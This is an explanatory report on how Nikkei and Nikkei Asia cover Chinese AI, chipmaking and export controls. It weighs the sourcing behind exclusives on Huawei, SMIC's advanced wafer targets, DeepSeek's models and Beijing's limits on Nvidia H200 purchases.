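# Nikkei's China bureau and its reporting on Chinese AI, chips and export controls

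## Who reports on China for Nikkei

Nikkei (日本経済新聞, Nihon Keizai Shimbun) is Japan's main business newspaper. Its China general bureau (中国総局) directs its reporting from China, which covers Chinese companies that build AI models (such as DeepSeek), the chips those models run on, and the American and Japanese rules that keep certain chips and machines out of China. Nikkei's English-language publication, Nikkei Asia, covers the same subjects with its own reporters, and some of the best-known Nikkei stories on Chinese chips appeared there. Readers abroad tend to call all of it "Nikkei", but the difference matters when judging a story, because a correspondent in Beijing and a chip reporter in Taipei talk to different people and run different risks.

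### One owner, several newsrooms

Nikkei Inc., the employee-owned parent company, began in 1876 with a paper that reported market prices. According to Nikkei Asia, the company has 1,500 journalists and 37 bases around the world. It publishes the Japanese daily and Nikkei Asia, which it launched in 2013 as the Nikkei Asian Review and renamed in 2020. It has also owned the *Financial Times* since 2015, when it bought the paper from the British company Pearson for £844 million.

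FCCJ's *Akito Tanaka* (2026) is an interview with Nikkei Asia's editor-in-chief in the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Tanaka said that Nikkei and the *Financial Times* never merged, that each makes its own business decisions, and that both newsrooms keep "full editorial independence". A *Financial Times* story about a Chinese chip factory is therefore the work of *Financial Times* reporters, whoever owns the paper. But Nikkei Asia and the *Financial Times* do share selected articles, work on joint projects and put both their names on a technology newsletter, #techAsia. A claim that appears in both places has been confirmed twice only if each newsroom did its own reporting.

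Nikkei also publishes in Chinese. Nikkei's *日本の大手新聞社で初の中国語サイト* (2022), a brochure for advertisers, describes a site that opened in March 2012, the first by a major Japanese newspaper. Its editors pick articles from the Japanese daily and its sister papers, translate them, and add columns. Chinese internet controls have affected the site since October 2017. It still distributes stories inside China through the platforms Weibo, WeChat and Toutiao, but only about 4 percent of the site's own visitors in March 2022 were in mainland China, against roughly 31 percent in Taiwan. (Some mainland readers may get round the controls with software that makes them appear to be elsewhere.)

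### The China general bureau

Hiroyuki Akita was a Nikkei correspondent in Beijing from 1994 to 1998 and later became a foreign affairs commentator for the paper, according to World Policy Conference's *Hiroyuki Akita*. Sonoko Watanabe ran the paper's Shanghai bureau from 2006 to 2009 after studying Chinese for a year at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to NGMF's *Sonoko Watanabe*.

Katsuji Nakazawa is a former head of Nikkei's China bureau. Hinrich Foundation's *Katsuji Nakazawa* describes his seven years in China, first as a correspondent and later as bureau chief, and his subsequent post in Tokyo as a senior staff and editorial writer. It is harder to establish who runs the bureau now, how many correspondents it has and which of them cover technology.

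A better count exists for the Japanese press as a whole. Lu (2020), in *国際ニュース報道における海外特派員の「認識の枠組み」に関する研究*, a doctoral thesis on Japanese newspapers' China correspondents, used a newspaper-industry yearbook to count 65 Japanese correspondents in Beijing and 64 in Washington in July 2017. China had become the foreign country that Japan's national papers and large news agencies covered most. These figures are nine years old and don't show Nikkei's share.

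Nikkei translates many of its Japanese stories into English, and Nikkei Asia says it draws on the daily's reporting network, so a report that a Beijing correspondent writes in Japanese can also appear in English and on the Chinese site. Journalists also move between publications. After Shanghai, Watanabe became editor-in-chief of the *Nikkei Asian Review*, Nakazawa writes for Nikkei Asia from Tokyo, and Akita spent the last three months of 2016 with the team that writes the *Financial Times*'s editorials.

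All this traffic makes it hard to tell from an English story who did the reporting. Photo credits are sometimes a clue. In August and September 2024, Nikkei Asia ran a story on the delivery company Meituan with a photo by Takashi Kawakami, and one on the carmaker Geely's satellites with a photo by Tomoko Wakasugi. Both may have been working in China for the Japanese daily at the time, but a photo credit doesn't show who wrote the article or which office they belonged to.

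### Taipei, Beijing and a shared dateline

Nikkei Asia's best-known chip reporters, Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li, work from Taipei and are not part of the China general bureau. In June 2025 they and their technology editor, Katherine Creel, received a prize for technology reporting from the Society of Publishers in Asia. Nikkei Asia's *Announcements* described the prize as recognition of the company's "work on China tech". Tanaka picked technology supply chains, particularly Taiwan's semiconductor industry, when FCCJ asked which coverage stood out.

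Taipei is a sensible base for reporting on Chinese chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, is Taiwanese, as are many firms that supply the industry. Their managers hear about Chinese competitors through customers and former colleagues. They know most about orders, equipment and hiring, and are less able to explain what officials in Beijing intend.

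Not all of Nikkei Asia's China coverage comes from those two reporters. Stella Xie wrote for it mainly about China and global trade before joining Nikkei's New York bureau in August 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Xie joining Nikkei's New York bureau*).

Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, an exclusive from December 2024, shows that the work of the two operations can be hard to tell apart. It describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, sent engineers to help smaller Chinese chip firms. The dateline, which shows where a story was reported, is "TAIPEI/BEIJING", so some of the work took place in each city. The credits at the foot list Creel as editor, along with a copy editor and the graphics and photo staff, but do not identify anyone from the China general bureau. One of the photographs is by Cheng. A bureau correspondent may have done the Beijing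 reporting, or Nikkei Asia may have had someone of its own there.

It is fair to credit the bureau only with what a byline or dateline supports. A story with a bureau correspondent's byline is the bureau's work. A Chinese dateline without one is evidence of reporting in China, but doesn't identify who did it. A story datelined only from Taipei belongs to Nikkei Asia. The Huawei exclusive is therefore a Nikkei Asia story with some reporting from Beijing, and calling it a China bureau scoop would be a guess.

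### Working as a foreign reporter in China

Tanaka told FCCJ that Nikkei faces many of the same difficulties as other foreign media in China, and answered "Not necessarily" when asked whether a Japanese newspaper has an easier time in Beijing than an American one. Tanaka gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how much visa refusals or surveillance have affected Nikkei's own staff.

The general conditions for foreign correspondents in China are clearer, and they got worse in 2026. In February the Chinese authorities ordered Vivian Wang, a *New York Times* correspondent in Beijing, to leave the country. Chinese officials cited a video appearance by Taiwan's president at an event the newspaper had held, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Xinhua reporter's visa revoked in retaliation for NY Times reporter's expulsion* (2026). On May 29 the US government revoked the visa of a reporter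 for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in retaliation. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China had warned in April of growing pressure on its members, according to Table.Media's *Authorities increase pressure on foreign correspondents* (2026).

None of these cases involved a Japanese correspondent, but the grounds for Wang's expulsion are relevant to Nikkei, which runs its own conferences and has reporters in Taiwan. If correspondents can lose their visas over a guest at a company event, they face risks beyond those from their own articles.

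Semafor's *Expulsion of NYT reporter shows China's dual-track visa strategy* (2026) found that China was severely limiting visas for foreign reporters, and that much of the serious news coverage of the country is now produced outside it. Nikkei Asia's chip reporting from Taipei fits this pattern, although Taiwan's importance to the chip industry would be reason enough to report from there.

Lu argues that Japanese correspondents can adjust fairly easily to Europe or the United States, where the political system and press environment are much like Japan's. China's political system, values and media policy all differ from Japan's, and Lu argues that reporters who rely on fixed ideas to explain them will produce stereotypes. Lu's evidence comes mainly from two general newspapers, the *Asahi* and the *Yomiuri*. A business daily may be less prone to stereotypes because its reporters spend more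 of their time on companies and prices, but Lu's work does not show whether this is so.

Correspondents can lose their visas, but employees who tell them about a Chinese company's chip plans have more to lose because they have to go on living in China. In the Huawei exclusive, every account of the engineering teams comes from unnamed executives, managers or "sources". Nikkei Asia gives no reason for the anonymity, which may reflect fear of the authorities or ordinary commercial secrecy. Because the sources are unnamed, outsiders cannot question them about their accounts.

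### Chinese partners

Nikkei does business in China as well as reporting on it. In May 2019 it announced a partnership with 36Kr, a Beijing company that publishes news about startups and technology. According to KrASIA's *Nikkei teams up with 36Kr in Asia tech news coverage* (2019), Japanese versions of 36Kr's startup reporting would run on Nikkei's online edition and in Nikkei Telecom, its business database. English articles from KrASIA, a 36Kr subsidiary, would run in the Nikkei Asian Review and on scoutAsia, a corporate data service that Nikkei and the *Financial Times* had developed together. The partners would also cooperate on corporate data and look into joint events. Nikkei said it wanted to boost its coverage of startups and technology in China and the rest of Asia, according to Nikkei Asia's *Nikkei partners with Chinese tech news site 36Kr*.

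KrASIA, in turn, republishes selected Nikkei Asia articles under what it calls an "ongoing partnership". Its *Nikkei Asia* page still carried new stories in 2026.

Nikkei also owned part of 36Kr for a time. When 36Kr filed for a $100 million IPO in New York in 2019, Global Venturing's *36Kr breaks IPO news* listed Nikkei among the investors who would have a chance to sell shares.

Six days before the 36Kr announcement, Nikkei held a business forum in Chongqing, a large city in China's interior. The programme, Nikkei's *Asia300 Global Business Forum* (2019), lists four organisers: the city government's information office, the city's commerce commission, the Chongqing Daily News Group and Nikkei. A member of the city's Communist Party standing committee was to open the afternoon, and the news group's party secretary was to speak at the reception. An anchorwoman from the news group was to moderate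 a panel called "In search of the new growth engine for Asia", on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. Editors from the Nikkei Asian Review were to moderate the summit as a whole and a second panel, on development banks.

Nikkei has older ties with national institutions. Since 2006 Nikkei, Xinhua and the Korean newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo* have held a yearly conference of Japanese, Chinese and South Korean elder statesmen, scholars and business leaders. In 2006 Nikkei also set up a media research institute with Tsinghua University.

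No available evidence shows that any of these arrangements changed what Nikkei's own reporters wrote. Under the 36Kr deal, some of the startup news on Nikkei's site comes from a Chinese company that also sells services to businesses, but readers can allow for that if they see the 36Kr name. Influence on Nikkei's own stories would be harder to spot because it would mostly involve reporters not writing certain stories.

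There is some evidence that Nikkei's ties to Chinese organisations have neither earned it special treatment nor softened its coverage. Chinese internet controls affected its Chinese site in 2017, despite eleven years of conferences with Xinhua, and Nikkei Asia published its Huawei exclusive five years after the partnerships of 2019. A proper test would compare how Nikkei covered 36Kr, its investors and Chongqing before and after 2019.

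Nikkei's public statements on independence are too general to explain how an editor should handle a story about a business partner or the co-host of a conference. Tanaka's remark about "full editorial independence" concerned the *Financial Times*. Yoichi Iwamoto, managing director of Nikkei's Hong Kong company, promised readers "unbiased news with a high degree of accuracy" in *Nikkei Expands its Presence in Hong Kong through Nikkei Markets*, a publicity piece from InvestHK, the Hong Kong government's investment agency.

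### Chips and export controls

Nikkei's reports on Chinese AI use a few terms from chipmaking and trade law. A chip factory prints circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts it into separate chips, so factories count their capacity in wafers per month. A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, named in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced process that fits more transistors into the same area, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. At the end of 2024, China's top chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC), could produce at 7 nm and Taiwan's TSMC at 3 nm. EUV lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, uses extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. They can reach 7 nm with older equipment by printing a layer in several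 passes, but this takes longer, costs more and produces more defective chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US Entity List contains foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American goods without such a licence. The US government added Huawei in 2019. American controls also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which allowed Washington to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

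## The reports on Huawei and SMIC

After American rules stopped TSMC from supplying it, Huawei needed Chinese factories for its phone processors and for Ascend, its line of AI chips. Two Nikkei Asia exclusives describe how Huawei and SMIC responded. The first, the December 2024 story datelined Taipei and Beijing, is about engineers Huawei sent to smaller firms. The second, from February 25, 2026, is about a national plan to make several times as many advanced chips. Most of the important claims in both come from unnamed sources.

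### Huawei's engineers at smaller firms

After a factory makes an AI processor, it has to be packaged, which means mounting it close to its memory on a densely wired base. Nvidia uses TSMC's packaging technology, CoWoS. According to Nikkei Asia, a team of Huawei engineers arrived in Jiangyin in 2022 to help SJ Semiconductor, then a little-known supplier, develop an alternative. Huawei also helped SiEn, a chipmaker in Shandong province, and SwaySure, a memory chipmaker in Shenzhen.

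| Claim in the December 2024 report | Source given |
|---|---|
| Huawei's chip-design unit sent an "elite task force" to SJ | One executive with knowledge of the matter |
| SJ's peak capacity is about a tenth of TSMC's | "Sources briefed on the matter", number not given |
| SiEn had a Huawei team, built two more plants, is test-producing 14 nm chips and aims for 7 nm | None |
| Huawei's support was instrumental in SwaySure's rapid progress | "Sources", number not given |
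| SwaySure is exploring high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need | "Nikkei Asia has learned" |
| Huawei hired hundreds of engineers with experience at firms such as TSMC and Intel and sent them to its partners | "Multiple industry managers" |

The account of SiEn is the most detailed but has the weakest support. A reader can't tell whether it came from an employee, a supplier or a public document. None of the four companies responded to Nikkei Asia.

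Some of the people quoted were cautious. One executive said packaging was easier than advanced chipmaking, and another, who saw "the shadow of Huawei" behind many Chinese firms, added, "I don't want to exaggerate things". Martijn Rasser of the data firm Datenna told Nikkei Asia that Huawei could get small quantities of good chips, but that the business was uneconomical because too few of the chips on each wafer worked. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin also thought it was uneconomical, but she expected China to manage with larger, less advanced chips for many purposes because it has plenty of electricity.

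Outside evidence supports the general picture better than the details. The US government put SiEn and SwaySure on the Entity List in the same month, shortly before the article appeared. That shows American officials were worried about both firms, though the listing may also have influenced the article. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that SiEn had legally bought chipmaking machines of the kind SMIC needed, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. SiEn had told its American suppliers that it would use the machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. If Nikkei Asia was right about the 14 nm test production and the 7 nm plans, SiEn was going beyond what it had told those suppliers.

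Huawei was also building its own factories. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the company spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27 percent in a year, and had become the world's fourth-largest buyer after spending almost nothing in 2022. Nikkei Asia presented Huawei's help mainly as good for the firms that received it. American Affairs, a US policy journal, says other Chinese chip firms are wary of Huawei's growing dominance and SMIC is under pressure to push its foreign machines to their limits for Huawei's designs.

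### The plan for 100,000 wafers

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported that SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor (China's second-largest contract chipmaker) and several firms linked to Huawei were expanding or preparing production at 7 nm or even 5 nm. KrASIA's republished copy has no reporter's name or dateline, so it doesn't show whether the China general bureau worked on the story.

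| Claim in the February 2026 report | Source given |
|---|---|
| China aims to raise advanced output from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 in one to two years | Two people |
| It aims to add a further 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030 | One of those two |
| SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, helped its Beijing plants copy the methods it uses in Shanghai | Three people |
| Hua Hong has joined the effort because governments demanded it | Three people |
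| Huawei has given Hua Hong some technical support | One person |
| Officials help decide how much factory capacity each chip designer gets | Two people |
| Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and newest Ascend chips use SMIC's N+3 process | None |

Two sources are stronger evidence for the figure than one only if they learned it separately. Two managers at equipment suppliers who sat through the same presentation by a Chinese customer would really be one source. Nikkei Asia doesn't say what jobs its two sources had or how they knew the target. It also doesn't say who set the target. It uses the phrase "China aims" and cites no ministry, plan or budget. At most, the two sources establish that the figure was circulating among insiders, not that the government had committed itself to it, still less that the factories could reach it.

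Sources may also gain from a big number. Equipment makers benefit if investors expect large orders, and Chinese officials may want Washington to conclude that its controls have failed. American supporters of tighter controls can use the same number to argue that the rules are too weak. SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond, which neither supports nor undermines the number. One executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not describe any of its plants as "advanced", so it was unlikely to confirm how many advanced wafers they make.

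Unnamed sources are more useful when they describe something that has already happened, because other people can discover it too. Nikkei Asia's three sources on Hua Hong, for example, were probably right. Reuters later reported, also from unnamed sources, that the Hua Hong group could make 7 nm-class chips and might reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). In June 2026 SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory added that SMIC was licensing its processes to Hua Hong because the government had told SMIC to (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

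Nikkei Asia's article said it was unclear whether output could reach the target when China cannot buy the best foreign machines, which still far outperform Chinese ones. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC said it was "hard to reach the sky in one step". Other sources said even a drastic increase was unlikely to meet China's own demand. Two named analysts supported parts of the story, though neither gave a wafer figure. Mark Li of Bernstein said checks with suppliers showed the leading chipmakers expanding, and Donnie Teng of Nomura said many AI chip designers were placing orders with SMIC.

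### How the figures changed

The republished article gives the figures "100,000 wafers" and "less than 20,000" without a time period. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) also gives them without one. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* adds "per month", and Asia Business Daily's *China Seeks to Expand Advanced Chip Production Fivefold* refers to "monthly output".

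They were almost certainly right to. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres and a Kirin 9030 takes up about 140, so a wafer holds at most 500 of them. If China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a year, it could make no more than 10 million phone processors, with nothing left over for AI chips. Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones a year, according to the research group Epoch AI.

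The second target was repeated less accurately. Nikkei Asia's source spoke of "an additional 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030". This most naturally means 500,000 on top of the first target of 100,000, for a total of 600,000, or at least 30 times current output. It could also mean 500,000 on top of current output, for a total of up to 520,000. The Tom's Hardware headline had China "targeting half a million monthly by 2030", a total of 500,000, although the story underneath kept the word "additional". The headline therefore understated the target by up to 100,000 wafers a month.

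*China's production of advanced chips to increase 25-fold*, Вакуленчик's article for the news site Logos Press, presents the total of 500,000 as a 25-fold rise and counts chips instead of wafers. It reports that China made no more than 20,000 7 nm chips a month. Since one wafer holds hundreds of phone processors, that figure understates Chinese output by a factor of several hundred.

Some outlets also blurred the sourcing. Reuters attributed both targets to "sources". TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) attributed the 500,000 figure to "some sources", though it came from one person. Asia Business Daily kept the distinction between the target given by two people and the 500,000 given by one.

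The distinction matters because the second target is so large. SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, for chips of every kind, was equivalent to 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to AnySilicon. That is about 488,000 wafers of 12 inches (300 mm), which have 2.25 times the area. The claim that China will add more than SMIC's entire capacity by 2030, all of it at the hardest nodes and without EUV machines, therefore rests on only one unnamed person.

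### How much China makes now

Nikkei Asia's starting figure of under 20,000 wafers is less than half SemiAnalysis's estimates. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put SMIC's advanced capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Both estimates seem to count the same nodes. SemiAnalysis counts 7 nm and below. Nikkei Asia gives no exact limit for "relatively advanced chips", but it describes the expansion as 7 nm or 5 nm and notes that the industry generally calls 10 nm and below advanced. Including 10 nm chips could only make its figure larger. Nikkei Asia also covers all of China, while SemiAnalysis covers only SMIC, which should also have made Nikkei Asia's figure higher.

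The gap may exist partly because SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, meaning what the lines could process, while Nikkei Asia's figure is for output. But this would explain the whole gap only if SMIC were using less than 45 percent of its advanced lines. A lack of orders can't be the reason for such low use, because Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than design skill.

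A better explanation is that some production lines are still missing machines. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's other co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the machines that go with it, so some of that equipment might not form production lines in 2026. Anyone who estimates capacity from equipment purchases could count those lines too soon. Nikkei Asia's two sources may also have had an old or partial figure, and SMIC publishes nothing that would settle the question.

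Other estimates do little to settle which figure is right. The CSIS sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. That target is close to SemiAnalysis's figure, but SMIC may not have met it. Tom's Hardware cited the bank UBS for an existing capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month across 28 nm and more advanced chips, which would support Nikkei Asia's lower number. But the UBS passage it quotes is about "capacity expansion", so the figures may be the capacity that factories add in a year.

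How ambitious the plan looks depends on the starting figure. The target of 100,000 wafers is five times Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000, but only a little more than double SemiAnalysis's 45,000, and SemiAnalysis already expected SMIC alone to reach 80,000 in 2027. The *Financial Times* had earlier reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to The Standard's *News of SMIC's bid to double 7 nm chip production*. Doubling would bring China close to the target by the end of 2026 if SemiAnalysis's figure is right, but would leave it below 40,000 if Nikkei Asia's is. The 100,000 target is therefore more believable than the "fivefold" increase in Nikkei Asia's headline.

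### What teardowns show about N+3

Nikkei Asia gave no source for its claim that the Kirin 9030 was made on N+3, SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process, but a laboratory can check this by buying a phone and cutting open the processor. Three weeks later, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reported that its teardown had found the same thing.

STEEL Team and colleagues did their own teardown. They used an electron microscope to measure the transistors and wiring in thin slices of the Kirin 9030 and of a cheap MediaTek phone processor made on N6, TSMC's improved version of its 7 nm process. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6. SMIC reached this density without EUV by printing the finest wires in several passes.

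Nikkei Asia described N+3 as "intended to deliver performance comparable to five-nanometer technology", but on these measurements it does not yet do so. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that SMIC would need a further process, N+4, with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, to match TSMC's 5 nm. The Kirin 9030 performs like Android flagship phones from three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores scores 20 percent higher on a standard test of whole-number calculations using 1 watt. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also describes denser chips that still lag in efficiency.

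The part of the claim about Ascend chips is harder to confirm. Epoch AI also states that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, uses N+3, but cites no teardown. This needs checking because Huawei has relied on foreign parts before. A teardown of its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies (individual pieces of silicon) from TSMC.

TechInsights doubted that N+3 would be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and a larger share of them would fail. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone-sized dies of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

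Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. With the defect rate from Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from about 18 percent to 35 percent. (Huawei's real defect rate isn't public.) TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) described smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way to get reasonable yields and large volumes. Nikkei Asia's claim is therefore plausible. It also doesn't conflict with TechInsights' original doubts, since Huawei could use N+3 for AI chips even if the process were too expensive to succeed commercially.

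### Progress by late 2026

The 100,000 target is due between February 2027 and February 2028, so it is too early to judge. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026 across all its products. Even if all of these were for advanced chips, SMIC would need two years at that rate to add the 80,000 the plan requires. Hua Hong's several thousand wafers a month would help only a little.

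SMIC has had an excellent year, but its results provide little information about advanced chips. Its quarterly revenue first reached $3 billion in the spring, when it was using 93.7 percent of its capacity (James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter. Zhao said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected, naming power, specialty memory and controller chips, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. These are mostly supporting parts made on older processes. The new machines that SMIC was considering in August were also for such chips, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

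More wafers may not produce many more AI chips. Nikkei Asia called factory capacity "a key bottleneck", but Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that memory had become the tighter limit on Ascend production, and Epoch AI agrees. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that there will be enough Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about 240,000 of them. The rest depend on slower memory, stockpiles or smuggling. SwaySure's work on HBM is therefore one of the more important things Nikkei Asia reported, though the first exclusive gave it only one sentence. Epoch AI expects SwaySure to be among the Chinese firms with meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

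In May 2026 Huawei announced a plan to match the density of 1.4 nm chips by 2031 by stacking layers of transistors, and SMIC's shares rose more than 18 percent. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) pointed out that mass-producing such chips would defy the industry's view that anything at 5 nm or beyond needs EUV. But Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers against the area of one, so its density figure isn't comparable with those of ordinary chips. Huawei is trying the technique in phones first, and the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030.

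## The reports on DeepSeek, Nvidia sales and export controls

Nikkei Asia relied on people inside the industry for its chip exclusives. Its coverage of DeepSeek, the AI company from Hangzhou, relied more on other news organisations and on analysts in Japan.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers, on January 20, 2025. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and shares in Nvidia and other American AI companies fell sharply. On January 29 Nikkei's Japanese newspaper ran a story, cited in a footnote by NLI Research Institute (2025), about an OpenAI and Microsoft investigation of DeepSeek.

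Nikkei Asia's *What is AI distillation and what does it mean for OpenAI?* explained the suspicion behind the investigation, which was that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The method is common and often uncontroversial, because many companies distil their own models.

| Claim in the article | Source given |
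|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI data | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI had seen evidence of distillation | OpenAI, speaking to the *Financial Times* |
| DeepSeek's V3 model cost $5.6 million to train | A DeepSeek paper |
| The cost figures in circulation were "probably way too low" | Kirk Boodry, Astris Advisory Japan |
| DeepSeek's impact would be "temporary and limited" | Kazuhiro Sugiyama, Omdia |
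| Distillation alone could not have produced a working model | An unnamed engineer |

Both damaging claims came from other newsrooms, and the evidence of distillation came from OpenAI, a competitor that had not made it public. Nikkei Asia itself contributed the interviews. It asked DeepSeek for comment and got no immediate reply, and it does not identify any interviewee as working in China. The republished copy has no byline or dateline.

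Nikkei Asia reported DeepSeek's $5.576 million training cost well, telling readers that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. In its paper, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nikkei Asia's comparison with GPT-4, which cost an estimated $100 million or more, was less helpful, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 almost two years earlier and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. The $5.576 million was also the cost of training V3, while the model that DeepSeek compared with OpenAI's o1 was R1, which it built on top of V3.

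The copying allegation is still in dispute. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal reviewers of their R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which may contain text written by other AI systems. Their denial therefore covers deliberate copying of OpenAI's reasoning but does not rule out that some OpenAI output went into the model. In April 2026 the White House's science and technology office accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of large-scale efforts to extract knowledge from American models. Many people took this to refer to DeepSeek.

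Sugiyama was right that the big companies would keep their market position, but underestimated DeepSeek's influence on research, which has been lasting and broad. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models, which trains them by rewarding good answers, might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026. Nikkei Asia's headline was *China's DeepSeek unveils V4 AI model in fresh challenge to US rivals*. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, was less impressed, calling V4's performance disappointing, though still a step forward for China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the American lead was holding.

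Reuters led with the chips. Its reporters in Beijing wrote that DeepSeek had worked closely with Huawei on V4 after relying on Nvidia in the past (Baptista, Wang and Pan (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). The work with Huawei was the more important part of the news for anyone trying to judge export controls.

A model that runs on Huawei chips may still have needed Nvidia chips for training. Training a model is much harder than running it, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without errors spreading between them. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Huawei's chips had been good enough to refine an existing DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

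DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering suitable ones in the fourth quarter, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On November 3 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Both reports describe intentions, and DeepSeek has reason to sound confident about its chip supply while it is raising money.

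### Beijing's limits on the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Exporters had little hope of getting a licence until January 13, 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy. Under the new policy, it reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, provided that they meet security requirements (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)).

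Two days later Nikkei Asia reported that Beijing was drafting rules of its own. It cited two people familiar with the matter, who said the central government would probably regulate the total volume of advanced AI chips that Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia and other foreign makers. That would allow some sales instead of banning them. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). Outlets that repeated the story credited Nikkei Asia and its unnamed sources, so their coverage doesn't show whether the China general bureau produced it.

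Some of this was already known. On December 9 the *Financial Times*, also citing two people, had reported that Chinese regulators were discussing how to permit limited access to the H200 (Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025)). In early January other reports described a temporary freeze on purchases, a possible requirement to buy Chinese chips alongside Nvidia's, and an instruction to buy the H200 only when "necessary" (The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026)). Nikkei Asia's new detail was that the central government was working on rules on total volume. It gave no figure for the limit, so later events could show only whether Beijing rationed the chips.

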